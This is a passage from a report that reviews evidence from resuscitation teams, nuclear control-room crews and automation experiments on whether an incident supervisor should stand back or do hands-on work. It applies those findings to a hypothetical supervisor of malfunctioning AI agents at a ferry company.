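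Airlines often object that their co-pilots are too inexperienced to fly the plane. Beveridge replied that these airlines trust the same co-pilots to supervise a captain who is flying, which arguably takes more skilled judgement than flying. A company that won't let an AI agent repair its payments code should likewise be careful about relying on that agent to catch a human supervisor's mistakes when she repairs the code herself.

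## Studies of resuscitation and trauma teams

Captains usually decide who flies, so airline records can't fully separate the effect of the captain's role from the difficulty of the flight. Researchers who study cardiac arrest can assign roles at random. When a patient's heart stops in hospital, a team performs cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). One person compresses the chest, another pushes air into the lungs through a mask, and others give electric shocks and drugs. The team leader acts as supervisor and can either direct these tasks or carry out one of them. Researchers can simulate the same emergency on a mannequin for different teams, telling some leaders to stand back and others to join in.

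### Lighthouse leadership

The advice that leaders should keep their hands off the patient goes back largely to Cooper and Wakelam (1999), who studied 20 real resuscitations at an English hospital. According to *Importance of leadership in cardiac arrest situations* (Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues, 2013), Cooper and Wakelam used a ten-statement questionnaire to rate the leader's behaviour, such as assigning tasks, planning the work and deciding how to do it. They also rated how well the team cooperated and carried out the resuscitation. Teams did better on both when the leader gave them more structure. Leaders who took a very active part in the treatment led less effectively, and their teams performed worse.

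Cooper and Wakelam compared the ideal leader to a lighthouse, which guides ships from a safe distance. They still wanted leaders to help occasionally if the team needed it, much as the 1979 nuclear rule allowed brief hands-on work.

Part of the finding is circular. The tenth statement in the questionnaire was that the leader remained "hands off" throughout, so a leader who touched the patient scored lower on leadership by definition. The link with poor task performance doesn't have this flaw, but it has several possible explanations:

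- Hands-on work distracted the leader, and the team suffered.
- The team was already struggling, so the leader stepped in.
- The team was short of people, which forced the leader to help and also made the resuscitation worse.
- The leader lacked training. Leaders with recent training in advanced life support were somewhat more likely to stand back, and they may also have known more about resuscitation.

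The advice is justified only if distraction explains the result, and 20 cases are too few to rule out other explanations. The sample was also biased. According to *Human factors in resuscitation*, a review of simulator research, the study excluded short resuscitations, so Cooper and Wakelam probably would not have counted a case in which a hands-on leader restarted a heart within a minute or two.

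### What the 2025 guidelines say

The advice entered international guidelines anyway. Kern, Tschan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Effects of team leaders’ position in cardiopulmonary resuscitation teams on leadership behavior* that it rested only on observational data.

Current American guidance stops short of banning hands-on work by the leader. The American Heart Association's *Team Dynamics* (2025), a one-page card, shows a suggested formation for six people. Three form a "resuscitation triangle" around the patient, with one compressing the chest, one managing the airway and one operating the defibrillator, which gives the shocks. The leader stands outside the triangle with the person who gives drugs and the person who keeps time. The leader assigns roles, makes treatment decisions and gives feedback, but also "assumes responsibility for roles not defined". That may add very little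 to the leader's work in a team of six, but in a team of three it could include operating the defibrillator.

European guidance puts more emphasis on preparation. The public draft of the *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025*, by Soar, Böttiger and colleagues, recommends that a hospital's resuscitation team meet at the start of each shift to allocate roles, and that it include people whose life-support course covered teamwork and leadership. The draft's recommendations for treating cardiac arrest in hospital do not cover where the leader should stand or which hands-on tasks the leader may do.

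Weak evidence is normal in this field. The American Heart Association (2025) reports that only 11 of the 760 recommendations in its new guidelines rest on the highest level of evidence.

### Forty teams, two ways of leading

Kern and colleagues tested the advice in a simulation centre at a Swiss university hospital. They divided 143 doctors, many of them general practitioners or still in specialist training, into 40 teams of three or four. Each team dealt twice with the same simulated emergency, in which a patient with chest pain had collapsed with ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers instead of pumping).

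For each run, the researchers drew lots to choose a leader. In one run, the leader had to lead "without touching anything". In the other, the leader stood at the patient's head and did any tasks needed there, which often include pushing air into the lungs. The researchers also drew lots to decide which of these came first. The leaders largely followed their instructions.

The researchers transcribed everything the teams said in the first four minutes and counted leadership statements, such as orders, decisions and plans. They also measured "hands-on time", which counts anyone's hands on the patient, not just the leader's, so "treatment time" is a less confusing name.

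| Measure | Hands-off leader | Leader at the head | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership statements by the leader | 28 | 23 | 5 (2 to 8) |
| Leader's share of the team's leadership statements | 59% | 50% | 9 points (2 to 15) |
| Leadership statements by the whole team | 48 | 47 | 1.6 (−1.2 to 4) |
| Treatment time in four minutes | 182 s | 180 s | 1.4 s (−7 to 10) |
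| Time to first shock | 117 s | 107 s | 9 s (−5 to 24) |
| Time to diagnosis of the heart rhythm | 97 s | 83 s | 14 s (−4 to 32) |
| Time to first critical decision | 31 s | 30 s | 1.3 s (−5 to 7) |
| Critical decisions by the team | 6.6 | 7.0 | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) |
| Errors the team detected | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.5) |

Hands-off leaders led more than leaders who stood at the patient's head, but their teams did not get more leadership overall. When the leader stood at the head, the other members gave more of the directions.

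The additional statements were mostly about assigning tasks and planning ahead. Some of them were inevitable, because a leader who may not touch anything has to ask others to do every task. Planning ahead is more interesting because it is close to what Endsley calls projection. Hands-off leaders did it about twice as often, but still made only 1.3 such statements in four minutes, compared with 0.6.

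More direction from the leader doesn't always help. In both versions, leaders made around 90% of the statements that led the team away from the official treatment steps, and team members acted on more than 90% of leadership statements. More than half of the teams gave adrenaline too early.

### How the trial measured awareness

Kern and colleagues assessed situational awareness by how long the team took to diagnose the heart rhythm and to make its first critical decision, such as starting compressions. Neither time differed significantly. They acknowledge that these times are stand-ins for awareness and don't fully measure it.

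The trial recorded times for the whole team, so they may not show what the leader noticed. If the leader is busy and a colleague reads the monitor, the recorded time is just as short. Hands-off leaders identified the rhythm themselves, or went straight to a shock, in 72% of runs, compared with 44% for leaders at the patient's head. This is the trial's best evidence that standing back helps a leader's own awareness. But a leader at the head might have seen the rhythm and let a colleague announce it, and teams with hands-off leaders did not reach the diagnosis any sooner.

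The two times also show only when somebody recognised the main problem, not whether the leader noticed anything outside the task. A comparable test in the ferry incident would record when somebody recognised the double charges, but not whether anyone remembered the backup.

### What 40 teams can rule out

"No significant difference" can mean that the role doesn't matter or that the trial was too small to show that it does. The confidence intervals help to distinguish the two. For treatment time, the interval runs from 7 seconds worse with a hands-off leader to 10 seconds better, out of 240 seconds, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. Hands-off leadership is also unlikely to bring the first shock forward by much more than 5 seconds, but it might delay it by 20 seconds.

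The trial by Kern and colleagues can't show whether hands-off leadership helps a team catch its mistakes, although better error detection is one of the main reasons for recommending it. They chose the size of the trial to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which for errors is about as many as a team caught in a whole run. Teams caught only about half an error per run on average, and the interval for the effect of hands-off leadership includes an increase of another half an error, which would double the number.

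Even the result for treatment time is compatible with a small benefit. Teams whose leaders made more leadership statements had somewhat more treatment time, with a correlation of 0.28. If the statements caused the improvement, five more of them would add about four seconds, given the spread of results in the trial, and an effect of that size is well within the interval. The causation might also run the other way, because a leader has more chance to talk when the team is working smoothly.

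The four-minute limit matters more than the number of teams. Kern and colleagues chose it because the first minutes of a cardiac arrest have the greatest influence on survival. But the official steps for those minutes are simple and the doctors had learned them, so they could work with few instructions. Harder questions come later, such as why the heart stopped and whether to change the treatment. Kern and colleagues suggest that hands-off leaders might do better then, but four minutes was too short to test this.

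A leader who stood back had little extra to notice, because the patient stayed in ventricular fibrillation whatever the team did and nothing else went wrong. In the second run, the team faced an emergency it had just seen. The order was random, so this doesn't favour either role, but it probably makes any difference between them smaller. Squeezing a bag of air every few seconds is also less absorbing than debugging code. The trial is good evidence that a leader can do a simple task during a familiar emergency without much harm to the treatment, but weak evidence about a supervisor who spends 15 minutes repairing software while other things are failing.

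### What leaders miss when they only watch

A Malaysian trial did include things for leaders to notice. In *Improving the position of resuscitation team leader with simulation (IMPORTS)*, Saiboon, Apoo and colleagues (2019) had 34 doctors each lead two simulated resuscitations of up to ten minutes, one from the patient's head and one from the foot. Four trained assistants gave the treatment both times. Kern and colleagues describe the results as agreeing with their own, but the trial compared where leaders stood and did not test command against hands-on work.

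The leaders' scores hardly depended on where they stood. They averaged 3.7 out of 5 for situational attentiveness at the head and 3.5 at the foot. That difference was not significant, nor were the small differences in error detection and decisions.

Saiboon and colleagues planned changes in the patient's condition and mistakes by the assistants, and raters recorded whether the leader detected each one. Almost every leader detected the changes in heart rhythm, which appeared on a monitor, but about 40% missed that the patient had stopped breathing. Roughly three-quarters missed a badly placed mask, and about as many missed breaths that were out of step with the compressions. The raters could judge only from what leaders said and did, so some leaders may have noticed these things without showing it.

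These leaders had no treatment task to distract them, and they still missed most of the errors with the mask. A supervisor who is free from hands-on work has time to look for problems, but she still has to know where to look. The ferry supervisor might follow every graph on her dashboard and overlook a passenger's message about a missing booking.

Leaders were also poor judges of how well they could see. Twenty-four of the 34 preferred to stand at the foot, mostly because they thought they could see better there, but only 10 of those 24 scored higher in that position. Leaders' ratings of their own performance were almost unrelated to their scores. Supervisors' reports that they see more from a distance, or that they kept the overall view while doing a repair, are weak evidence of what they noticed.

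A 2024 eye-tracking trial by Loganathan offers a more direct comparison, between dedicated leaders and leaders who also managed a newborn's airway. According to *EIT 6317 Data Tables*, which the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR) compiled for a review of hospital teams, performance was similar, but workload was higher without a dedicated leader. The trial had only six simulations, so it could have missed even a large difference in performance.

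Some leaders can't do hands-on work because they lead remotely. The same tables include Butler's 2019 trial of 20 simulated resuscitations of children, in which a senior doctor led either from the room or by video link. Overall teamwork was similar, but participants reported a higher workload when the leader was remote. In Peltan's 2022 trial of 71 simulated cases, hospital teams with a remote intensive-care doctor more often identified the cause of the arrest, but the time without compressions didn't change. The remote doctor apparently helped with diagnosis but did little for the manual work.

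### A second person to watch

A team can also help its leader keep an overall view by having someone else do some of the monitoring. In *The impact of CPR coach presence and position on team leader*, Mormando, Capogna and colleagues (2026) tested a separate coach who watches the quality of chest compressions and corrects them as they happen.

One study compared 42 teams of junior doctors in a ten-minute emergency. Some teams had a coach who stood by the defibrillator, some had a coach who moved around the room, and the rest had no coach. Leaders averaged 1.5 on the overall rating scale in all three groups. The teams' clinical scores were 8, 8 and 9 out of 11, with no significant difference.

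Unlike Kern and colleagues, they set out to show that the leaders' performance was equivalent, and by their test it was. But the margin they chose in advance was wide. It allowed the type of team to account for up to 10% of the variation in scores, which could mean a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations between the best and worst groups. The result therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit or a noticeable harm.

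Every team had four doctors, so teams with a coach had one fewer doctor to give treatment. The coached teams did not do significantly worse, but they did not do significantly better either, perhaps because the coaches had only an hour of special training and the doctors were inexperienced. Mormando and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of seven studies in which coached teams tended to have shorter pauses in compressions, though the certainty of that evidence was low or very low.

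Other forms of help look more promising. According to ILCOR's tables, a randomised trial of 20 simulations (Pallas, 2021) tested adding a nursing leader beside the medical leader. This lowered the medical leader's mental workload, and the teams gave shocks sooner and corrected more poor compressions. In another simulation trial (Neveln, 2023), some newborn-resuscitation teams had a timekeeper and others had an extra person to help with treatment. The timekeeper greatly reduced timing errors, while the extra helper had little effect on these errors.

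Neveln's result applies directly to the ferry supervisor. A timekeeper doesn't need the overall view or much expertise, but would have remembered the backup at 03:00. If she can get only one helper, someone who watches the clock and interrupts her may help more than a second programmer.

Simply naming a leader may achieve less. Hunziker, O'Connell and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of designated leadership and team-size on cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, randomly assigned 90 teams of students either to have an appointed leader or to let one emerge. Treatment time averaged 103 seconds with an appointed leader and 106 without, and the interval for the effect of appointing one runs from 16 seconds worse to 10 seconds better. Teams without an appointed leader gave the first shock sooner, but their compression technique was poorer. The trial did not test whether the leader should touch the patient,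 but it does suggest that naming a leader on a rota won't by itself improve an incident response.

### Stepping in and stepping back

The best-known example of leaders moving between roles comes from trauma units. Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamic Delegation*, observed and interviewed teams at a trauma centre, where seriously injured patients arrive with little warning and team membership often changes. Senior doctors repeatedly handed active leadership to a junior doctor and took it back, sometimes during one patient's treatment. They were more likely to take over when the patient was in serious danger or the junior doctor seemed unable to cope, and they stepped back once the situation allowed.

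Klein and colleagues argued that this practice kept treatment reliable while the juniors learned to lead. Their study supports the view that a supervisor's role should change with the incident. The practice also addresses Bainbridge's concern about lost skill, because senior doctors keep practising and junior ones gain experience under supervision. But this was a qualitative study of one centre, so while it shows that experienced teams can work this way, it can't show that their patients did better than they would have under a leader who always stood back.

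A lone supervisor's situation also differs from the trauma unit's. There, senior and junior doctors passed leadership back and forth, and both stayed in the room when the senior doctor gave it up. The senior doctor could keep watching, and the junior doctor had seen what led up to each change of leader. If the ferry supervisor leaves command to repair the payments agent, nobody takes over from her. She would need a colleague who had followed the incident with her, and a clear handover of the kind that was missing at Salem.

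A supervisor can step in without taking over. The 2013 review by Hunziker and colleagues describes a simulator study in which senior doctors arrived after a junior doctor had begun to lead. The seniors helped more when they asked questions that drew attention to possible problems than when they took charge and gave orders. A question such as "What happens to the bookings at three o'clock?" takes a few seconds and leaves the person who knows the current state in command. When an AI agent fails, the cause will often be unclear. The same review suggests that an unclear diagnosis calls for a leader who guides the discussion, while firm direction suits emergencies with known steps.

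### When a small team can spare a pair of hands

Whether a leader can stand back depends first on how many tasks can't wait. The American Heart Association's triangle has three such tasks, so the leader becomes free when a fourth person arrives. In a team of three, if the leader does none of these tasks, one goes undone or another person has to do two.

The teams in Kern and colleagues' study had three or four doctors, plus a nurse who would do any task on request. Even in the smallest teams, a hands-off leader had three other people to call on. The finding that treatment was no worse may therefore not apply to a team of two or three with no one else to ask.

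Once the urgent tasks are covered, adding rescuers seems to help little. In the 2018 trial of student teams, treatment time averaged 103 seconds with three rescuers and 106 with six. The interval for the difference runs from 8 seconds worse to 16 better, so doubling the team had at most a modest effect. Lindkvist-Viggers, Carballo-Fazanes and colleagues (2025), in *EIT 6317 Best Practices for In-hospital Cardiac Arrest Team Composition*, reviewed 37 studies and found that smaller teams had a higher workload, while larger ones spent a smaller share of the time on compressions, perhaps partly because difficult cases attract more people. They conclude that the ideal team size is unknown and that team organisation is not consistently linked to survival.

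The number of people available also changes during an emergency. In the first minute there may be more tasks than people, and the steps are familiar, so a leader can help with little loss of oversight. Later, more people arrive and the decisions become harder, so an overview becomes more useful relative to the leader's hands-on help. This suggests a practical rule that the leader works on a task until somebody arrives who can take it over, and then stands back. Leaders can also notice a new arrival more easily than their own absorption in a task. No trial has tested this rule, and in Kern and colleagues' trial the leaders kept one position for the whole run.

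The ferry supervisor starts with fewer people than any of these teams, but she can pause part of her work, whereas nobody can pause a cardiac arrest. Stopping the payments agent and the database agent immediately reduces the number of urgent tasks. The company then sells no tickets for a while, but the lost sales are reasonable if she uses the time to look at the whole incident. If she starts on the repair instead, it takes up the time she has just freed.

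## Studies of nuclear control-room crews

Full-scale simulators let researchers run simulated emergencies for hours with professional reactor crews, whereas the main resuscitation trial lasted four minutes. Simulators would be a good place to test the 1979 rule by assigning supervisors to either command or hands-on work, as the resuscitation researchers did with team leaders. No published study appears to have done this with reactor crews. In the closest one, the supervisor's job changed only because the researchers had made the crew smaller.

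### The Halden staffing study

Some companies designing more automated reactors in the 1990s expected to run them with fewer people. One design needed only one operator in the control room during normal operation. *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors* (Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau, 2000) tested eight crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland to find out how reducing crew size would affect performance.

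Four crews worked in Loviisa's training simulator, which has a large conventional control room. The other four went to the Halden laboratory in Norway, where operators sat close together at computer screens around a shared overview display, and more safety systems started automatically. At each site, two crews had the normal four people and two had fewer. The smaller crews at Loviisa had three people, including a supervisor who only supervised. Those at Halden had two, so the supervisor also did one of the operators' jobs. These were the only two crews in which the person in command did hands-on work by design.

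Every crew faced the same five emergencies, which lasted from one to two and a half hours. Three were easy to recognise and had clear procedures. The other two had misleading symptoms or moved so fast that the crew might not find the right procedure in time.

Hallbert and colleagues froze the simulator several times in each emergency and gave everyone 18 multiple-choice questions about how readings such as pressures and water levels had changed, were changing and would change. Half the questions were about the reactor's own cooling circuit and half were about the steam and turbine side. The researchers checked the answers against the simulator's records and deducted marks both for missing a change and for reporting one that had not happened. In the ferry incident, one question might be whether the number of valid bookings had risen, fallen or stayed the same since the last pause.

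The questionnaire is a better test of a person's overall view of the plant than timing a diagnosis, because it covers areas they may not have been working on. It is a weaker test of comprehension, because someone could know that the pressure was falling without knowing that a valve was open. The crews had also seen the questionnaire beforehand, which may have prompted them to watch trends more closely than usual.

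| Control room | People | Supervisor's job | Awareness | Experts' rating of the crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4 | Supervising only | Higher | High |
| Conventional | 3 | Supervising only | Lower | Clearly the lowest |
| Advanced | 4 | Supervising only | Lower | High |
| Advanced | 2 | Supervising and operating | Higher | High, slightly above the rest |

Awareness fell in all the groups when the fault began. Most then recovered at least partly, but the three-person crews tended to keep losing awareness, even though their supervisor had no other job. In the advanced control room, crews with a hands-on supervisor knew more about the state of the plant than those whose supervisor stood back. Their advantage was clearest in the emergencies with misleading symptoms, which probably most resemble a failure of AI agents.

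This result is only limited evidence against the nuclear rule, because the researchers had also halved the crew, and two people at a shared display may keep each other informed more easily than four. Hallbert and colleagues attribute the result to the design of the room, which suited a small crew.

Chance is also a serious possibility with so few crews. If neither crew size nor the supervisor's role mattered, and the four crews in the advanced room differed only in ability, a random division would put the two best crews in the two-person group one time in six. Crews of the two sizes also differed in awareness before any fault had begun. The statistical tests don't remove these doubts, because they treat repeated scores from the same few crews as largely separate observations. Hallbert and colleagues also took seriously any result that chance would produce up to one time in five, because they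 considered missing a real difference as bad as reporting a false one.

### What overloaded supervisors let go

The supervisors who also worked as operators reported a much higher workload than anyone else in the study. In the debriefings, they doubted that they could work effectively under such stress. There is little sign that this workload damaged their awareness, although on the narrowing account it should have. Half of a two-person crew's answers came from the supervisor, so a severe loss of awareness would probably have noticeably lowered the crew's average.

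They may have had little capacity left, however. Hallbert and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance held steady as workload rose, then suddenly collapsed. The advanced plant also gave crews more time to respond. After a total loss of feedwater, for example, its steam generators took about twice as long to boil dry as those in the conventional simulator. A supervisor who can combine two jobs in a slow plant might fail in a faster system, and a payments agent can charge hundreds of cards long before a steam generator would boil dry.

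Across both sites, the smaller crews completed the critical tasks about as well as the larger ones but did worse at stabilising and cooling the plant afterwards. Hallbert and colleagues think the smaller crews dropped tasks they didn't regard as critical. This is a sensible way to cope if people judge correctly which tasks are critical.

### Reading the procedure aloud

In many American crews, the supervisor who directs the emergency response stays away from the controls, but reading the emergency procedure aloud still takes much of their attention. For example, the supervisor reads a step and asks an operator for the pressure. The operator finds the gauge and calls out the number, and the supervisor decides whether it satisfies the step. If it does, they go on to the next step. If it doesn't, the supervisor orders an operator to carry out the fallback action listed in a second column on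 the page.

The supervisor must also remember information that is no longer on the page, such as which earlier steps still apply and which readings mean the crew should switch to a different procedure. The supervisor is therefore tied to one document, and the operators spend much of their time fetching numbers for it. *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (Roth and O'Hara, 2002), a study of what happened when a computer took over part of this work, describes the traditional crew as functioning "essentially as one cognitive unit". This helps the crew coordinate, but it also means that everyone tends to look at whatever the current step concerns.

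A good procedure can make up for this by directing the crew's attention around the whole plant. A supervisor absorbed in a procedure may see more than one absorbed in a repair, but only if the procedure fits the emergency. If the ferry company had a checklist for a slow bank, it might lead the supervisor quickly to the payments agent but leave out the bookings backup.

*Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation* (Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal, 2006) describes a simulator exercise in which a crew followed the emergency procedure and set the reactor's pressure to 80 bar. The instructor stopped the exercise and said the crew should first have checked a graph of pressure against temperature, even though the procedure gave the instruction without conditions. The operators understood at once that the cooling water might boil, but replied that they would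 be in trouble if they didn't follow the procedure.

They had the knowledge and could have looked at the graph, but they expected their employer to hold them to the text, so their mistake was not simply a lapse of attention. Freeing a supervisor from reading aloud would not remove that pressure. However, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis found in 1994 that other crews, using paper procedures, judged whether each step suited the plant's condition and occasionally departed from its literal wording.

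In 2013 EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, published *Conduct of Operations for Control Room Personnel* for plants that burn fossil fuels. It treats a broad perspective as the normal method of oversight, but expects a supervisor to be more likely to check the details of an activity personally during a disturbance, when conditions change quickly. The 1979 nuclear rule warned against deep involvement in those conditions. Neither document is a test of crews, but EPRI's guidance suggests that keeping a broad view in an emergency is one industry's choice, and that others can reasonably choose differently.

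### An independent watch at Beznau

The Swiss plant Beznau changed both the supervisor's tools and the division of work when it modernised its control rooms. In 1997, Roth and O'Hara watched five crews of four to six people train with the new systems. A computer now displayed the emergency procedure with the current readings beside each step. It checked whether each step was satisfied, suggested where to go next and tracked the conditions that a reader of the paper version had to remember. The supervisor still decided when to move on and could override the suggestion, but only the operators could work the plant's equipment.

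The supervisor no longer needed operators to read out numbers, so the plant's managers gave them a separate job. Immediately after a reactor shutdown, the supervisor worked through the procedure alone while the operators watched a new alarm display and, without asking permission, manually started any safety system that had failed to start automatically. The shift engineer, whose job resembled that of an American shift technical advisor, kept track of the overall situation and checked that each change of procedure suited the state of the plant.

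At Beznau, the supervisor in command had less to do but was still following one document and did not have the overview. The protection came from other people looking at the plant in other ways. An example with invented figures shows why their independence matters. Suppose a supervisor overlooks one wrong turn in ten, and the engineer, looking at separate information, overlooks two in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 2% of wrong turns. If the engineer accepts the supervisor's account instead, both will miss 10%.

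The same independence can leave people with different understandings of the emergency. With paper procedures, operators hear every step and know which one the supervisor has reached. At Beznau, the supervisor had to announce only important steps and changes of procedure. Roth and O'Hara thought the crew might use the time this saved to discuss the state of the plant as a whole, or might just talk less and lose track of what the others were doing. Some effective teams do talk less than poor ones, but their members have to know what to pass on and when.

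Overall, Roth and O'Hara found that the new systems reduced workload and supported the crews' performance. They also described cases where crews correctly steered the computer away from the path it was following. They concluded that the new arrangement could make crews more reliable, but only if people communicated well enough to keep a shared understanding.

The researchers observed these crews without varying anyone's role, and they did not measure performance numerically. The crews were in their first week of full simulator training, the systems still had faults, and the instructors had deliberately chosen straightforward emergencies. The engineer also did less than the job description suggests. Instructors usually sent him out before the reactor shut down and called him back about ten minutes into the emergency, so that he would not know how it had begun. This gave the crew a fresh opinion,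 but until he returned, nobody's main job was to keep the overview. If the ferry supervisor woke a colleague, he or she would likewise get a fresh opinion but have nobody dedicated to the overview until the colleague arrived.

### Shift supervisors at work

Another way to free the supervisor is to have someone else read the procedure. Carvalho and colleagues studied a plant where the foreman, the second most senior person in the crew, did the reading. They observed five crews for 40 hours, and spent 24 of those hours in the real control room while the reactor was being shut down, tested or restarted. Like Roth and O'Hara, the researchers only observed, and did not test what anyone knew about the state of the plant.

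When something unexpected happened, the foreman stopped reading and walked over to the operators. During one two-hour period of an ordinary shutdown, he visited their workstations nearly 40 times. He alternated between a task that absorbed him and a wider view, much as the third position in this debate recommends, although nobody had designed his job that way. Because he read aloud, everyone could tell when he stopped, which they couldn't with a supervisor working silently at a screen.

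The shift supervisor did not have to read the procedure, but other people quickly claimed his attention. He signed permits for maintenance work, settled disagreements, passed messages between managers and operators, and approved every improvised solution. These demands could affect his decisions. One night, instrument tests were scheduled for right after the reactor shut down at 23:30, but the test instructions required a cold reactor, and cooling would take at least six more hours. The supervisor sent a technician to find out which conditions were necessary. The technician came back five minutes later without a clear answer. The supervisor, saying he had a lot of other things to do, let him go ahead.

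Alarms then sounded repeatedly, and the automatic protection began to block important equipment, including part of the system that removes heat from the reactor. The reactor operator could not tell whether the tests or a real fault had caused this. The supervisor stopped the tests at about 02:00, allowed them again at 04:00 and stopped them for good at 05:15. He later told the researchers, "I should not have authorized those tests". He had agreed to them because the plant had so little time for the shutdown.

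Carvalho and colleagues saw no danger in the tests themselves, because the reactor was already off. But the supervisor, who was in the command role and had no hands-on work, made a poor decision because too many people wanted something from him. The shift supervisor during the Robinson fire also lost the overall view because of command tasks. At the ferry company, the equivalent decision is whether to let the night's software update go ahead. If it ran while the payments and database agents were failing, the supervisor there could no longer tell which errors came from the update.

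Later that morning, a supervisor did well without taking a hands-on role. The operators had switched off two pumps, and the pressure rose slightly above the limit of an automatic interlock, which blocked one of the three circuits cooling the reactor. Two crews were in the room for the shift change. They considered bypassing the interlock at a circuit breaker, but one operator remembered a way to lower the pressure by hand. The arriving supervisor listened to the proposal and approved it in a few words, and the circuit came back into operation. He didn't need to know the method himself because his crew had seen the problem before and felt free to suggest a solution. A supervisor of AI agents may not have such a crew.

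Carvalho and colleagues propose some cheap remedies, such as having a senior operator help the supervisor with permits during planned shutdowns and installing displays around the plant that show the reactor's status. In two hours of that first evening, the reactor operator had answered 30 phone calls. About half of the callers asked how the shutdown was going, and another 40% asked about things unrelated to operating the plant. A public status page would similarly spare the ferry supervisor calls from managers wanting news.

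### AI assistants and crews with several reactors

An AI assistant in a control room could follow the procedure and check the readings, leaving the supervisor to look at the whole plant, or it could watch the whole plant while the supervisor concentrates on one problem. No simulator study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared these arrangements, or to have isolated the supervisor's role in a crew with an AI assistant. Beznau's computer is a useful precedent for the first arrangement, although it followed a written procedure and did not have to interpret an unfamiliar fault. Taking work away from the supervisor there did not by itself make the supervisor the person with the overview, and the managers still had to assign that role to someone.

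Some companies plan to run several small modular reactors from one control room, which would put the supervisor in a position closer to the ferry supervisor's. A supervisor absorbed in one reactor could miss a fault in another. According to *Staffing in small modular reactors*, staffing policy for such plants is still an open question, and the answer may depend on the level of automation and how crews communicate. The Halden staffing study can't settle the question because each crew looked after only one reactor. No other large study of crew configurations followed for more than twenty years.

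A direct test would use the same number of people, the same screens and the same two reactors in every run. Researchers would randomly assign the supervisor either to deal personally with a fault in the first reactor or to direct an operator to do it. They would then introduce a less noticeable fault in the second reactor and record when the supervisor noticed it. They would also pause the simulator to ask the supervisor about both reactors, as Hallbert and colleagues did with the two sides of one plant. The answers would show whether a supervisor who missed the second fault had lost track of that reactor or had seen the readings and misunderstood them.

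## Experiments with people supervising automation and AI agents

Experiments on people who supervise machines are closer to the ferry supervisor's situation than studies of crews are. Machines rarely signal uncertainty unprompted, as a colleague might, and there may be no one else to take a task that the supervisor declines.

### When the automation fails

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the classic experiment. Participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. The experiment compared five levels of control: the person decided everything, the system made suggestions, it acted once the person agreed, it acted unless the person objected, or it decided alone. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

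People with low awareness took longer to reach decisions after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Full automation mainly reduced comprehension. Participants took in the basic facts but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. If so, telling supervisors to look at their screens more often would not help much.

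Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it covered later stages or did more within a stage. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that three-quarters of the pairs of systems come in the same order in both rankings.

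| What happened as automation increased | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situational awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation therefore helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. The finding on awareness is less solid than the average suggests, since five of the 11 experiments found a loss, four found no effect, and two found a gain. Endsley herself, with Kaber, reported one of the gains in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

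The trade-off was steepest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. But only two of the six appear to have tested recovery by hand, so the second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The rankings also recorded only whether a difference was statistically significant, so they can't show whether recovery took ten seconds longer or ten minutes longer. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

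Despite these weaknesses, the results are a reasonable argument against having supervisors only watch. A person who leaves the decisions to a machine saves effort while it works but is less able to take over when it fails.

### Whether a commander is only watching

A supervisor who assigns tasks and decides what happens next still chooses the actions, even though she doesn't carry them out, so she is not a pure watcher in this sense. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions supports awareness because of the generation effect, in which people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. The ferry supervisor might get this benefit by deciding to stop both faulty agents and postpone the backup, even if she reads none of the payments code.

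Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class supervisory control itself as a form of out-of-the-loop performance, along with monitoring and passive information processing. Onnasch and colleagues also recommend that people who may have to recover manually have some involvement in carrying out actions, not just in choosing them.

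The disagreement matters less once it is clear what the supervisor will have to do next. A supervisor who may have to repair the payments agent herself needs recent practice with the code, which giving orders won't provide. If she will go on directing, she needs to know the state of the service and her options, and making the decisions should help with that.

If she only approves an agent's proposals, she may lose this benefit and go back to just watching. A simple safeguard would be for her to decide what she would do before reading each proposal.

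The experiments apply more to the hours before the incident than to the supervisor's choice between command and hands-on work when it begins. Until 02:10 her agents choose their own actions and she watches, whichever role she takes afterwards. She may start the incident with a poor understanding of the payments agent, which would make her worse at either role. Few of the experiments tested what a supervisor misses elsewhere while reading an agent's code.

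The experiments that tested recovery also used failures that were easy to notice, because the automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task. The ferry company's payments agent keeps working but charges cards twice, so somebody first has to notice that it has failed.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more generally that researchers can use such results to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. Six agents whose faults worsen each other may well count as complex. The direction of the finding is probably still worth taking seriously, but the effect could be quite a bit larger or smaller at the ferry company.

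### One person and many machines

Supervisors of several machines often share the planning with a computer. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied people directing a simulated network of unmanned vehicles. A scheduling system generated new plans and, at one of three rates, prompted the operator to consider them. Operators could wait for the prompts or request new plans at any time.

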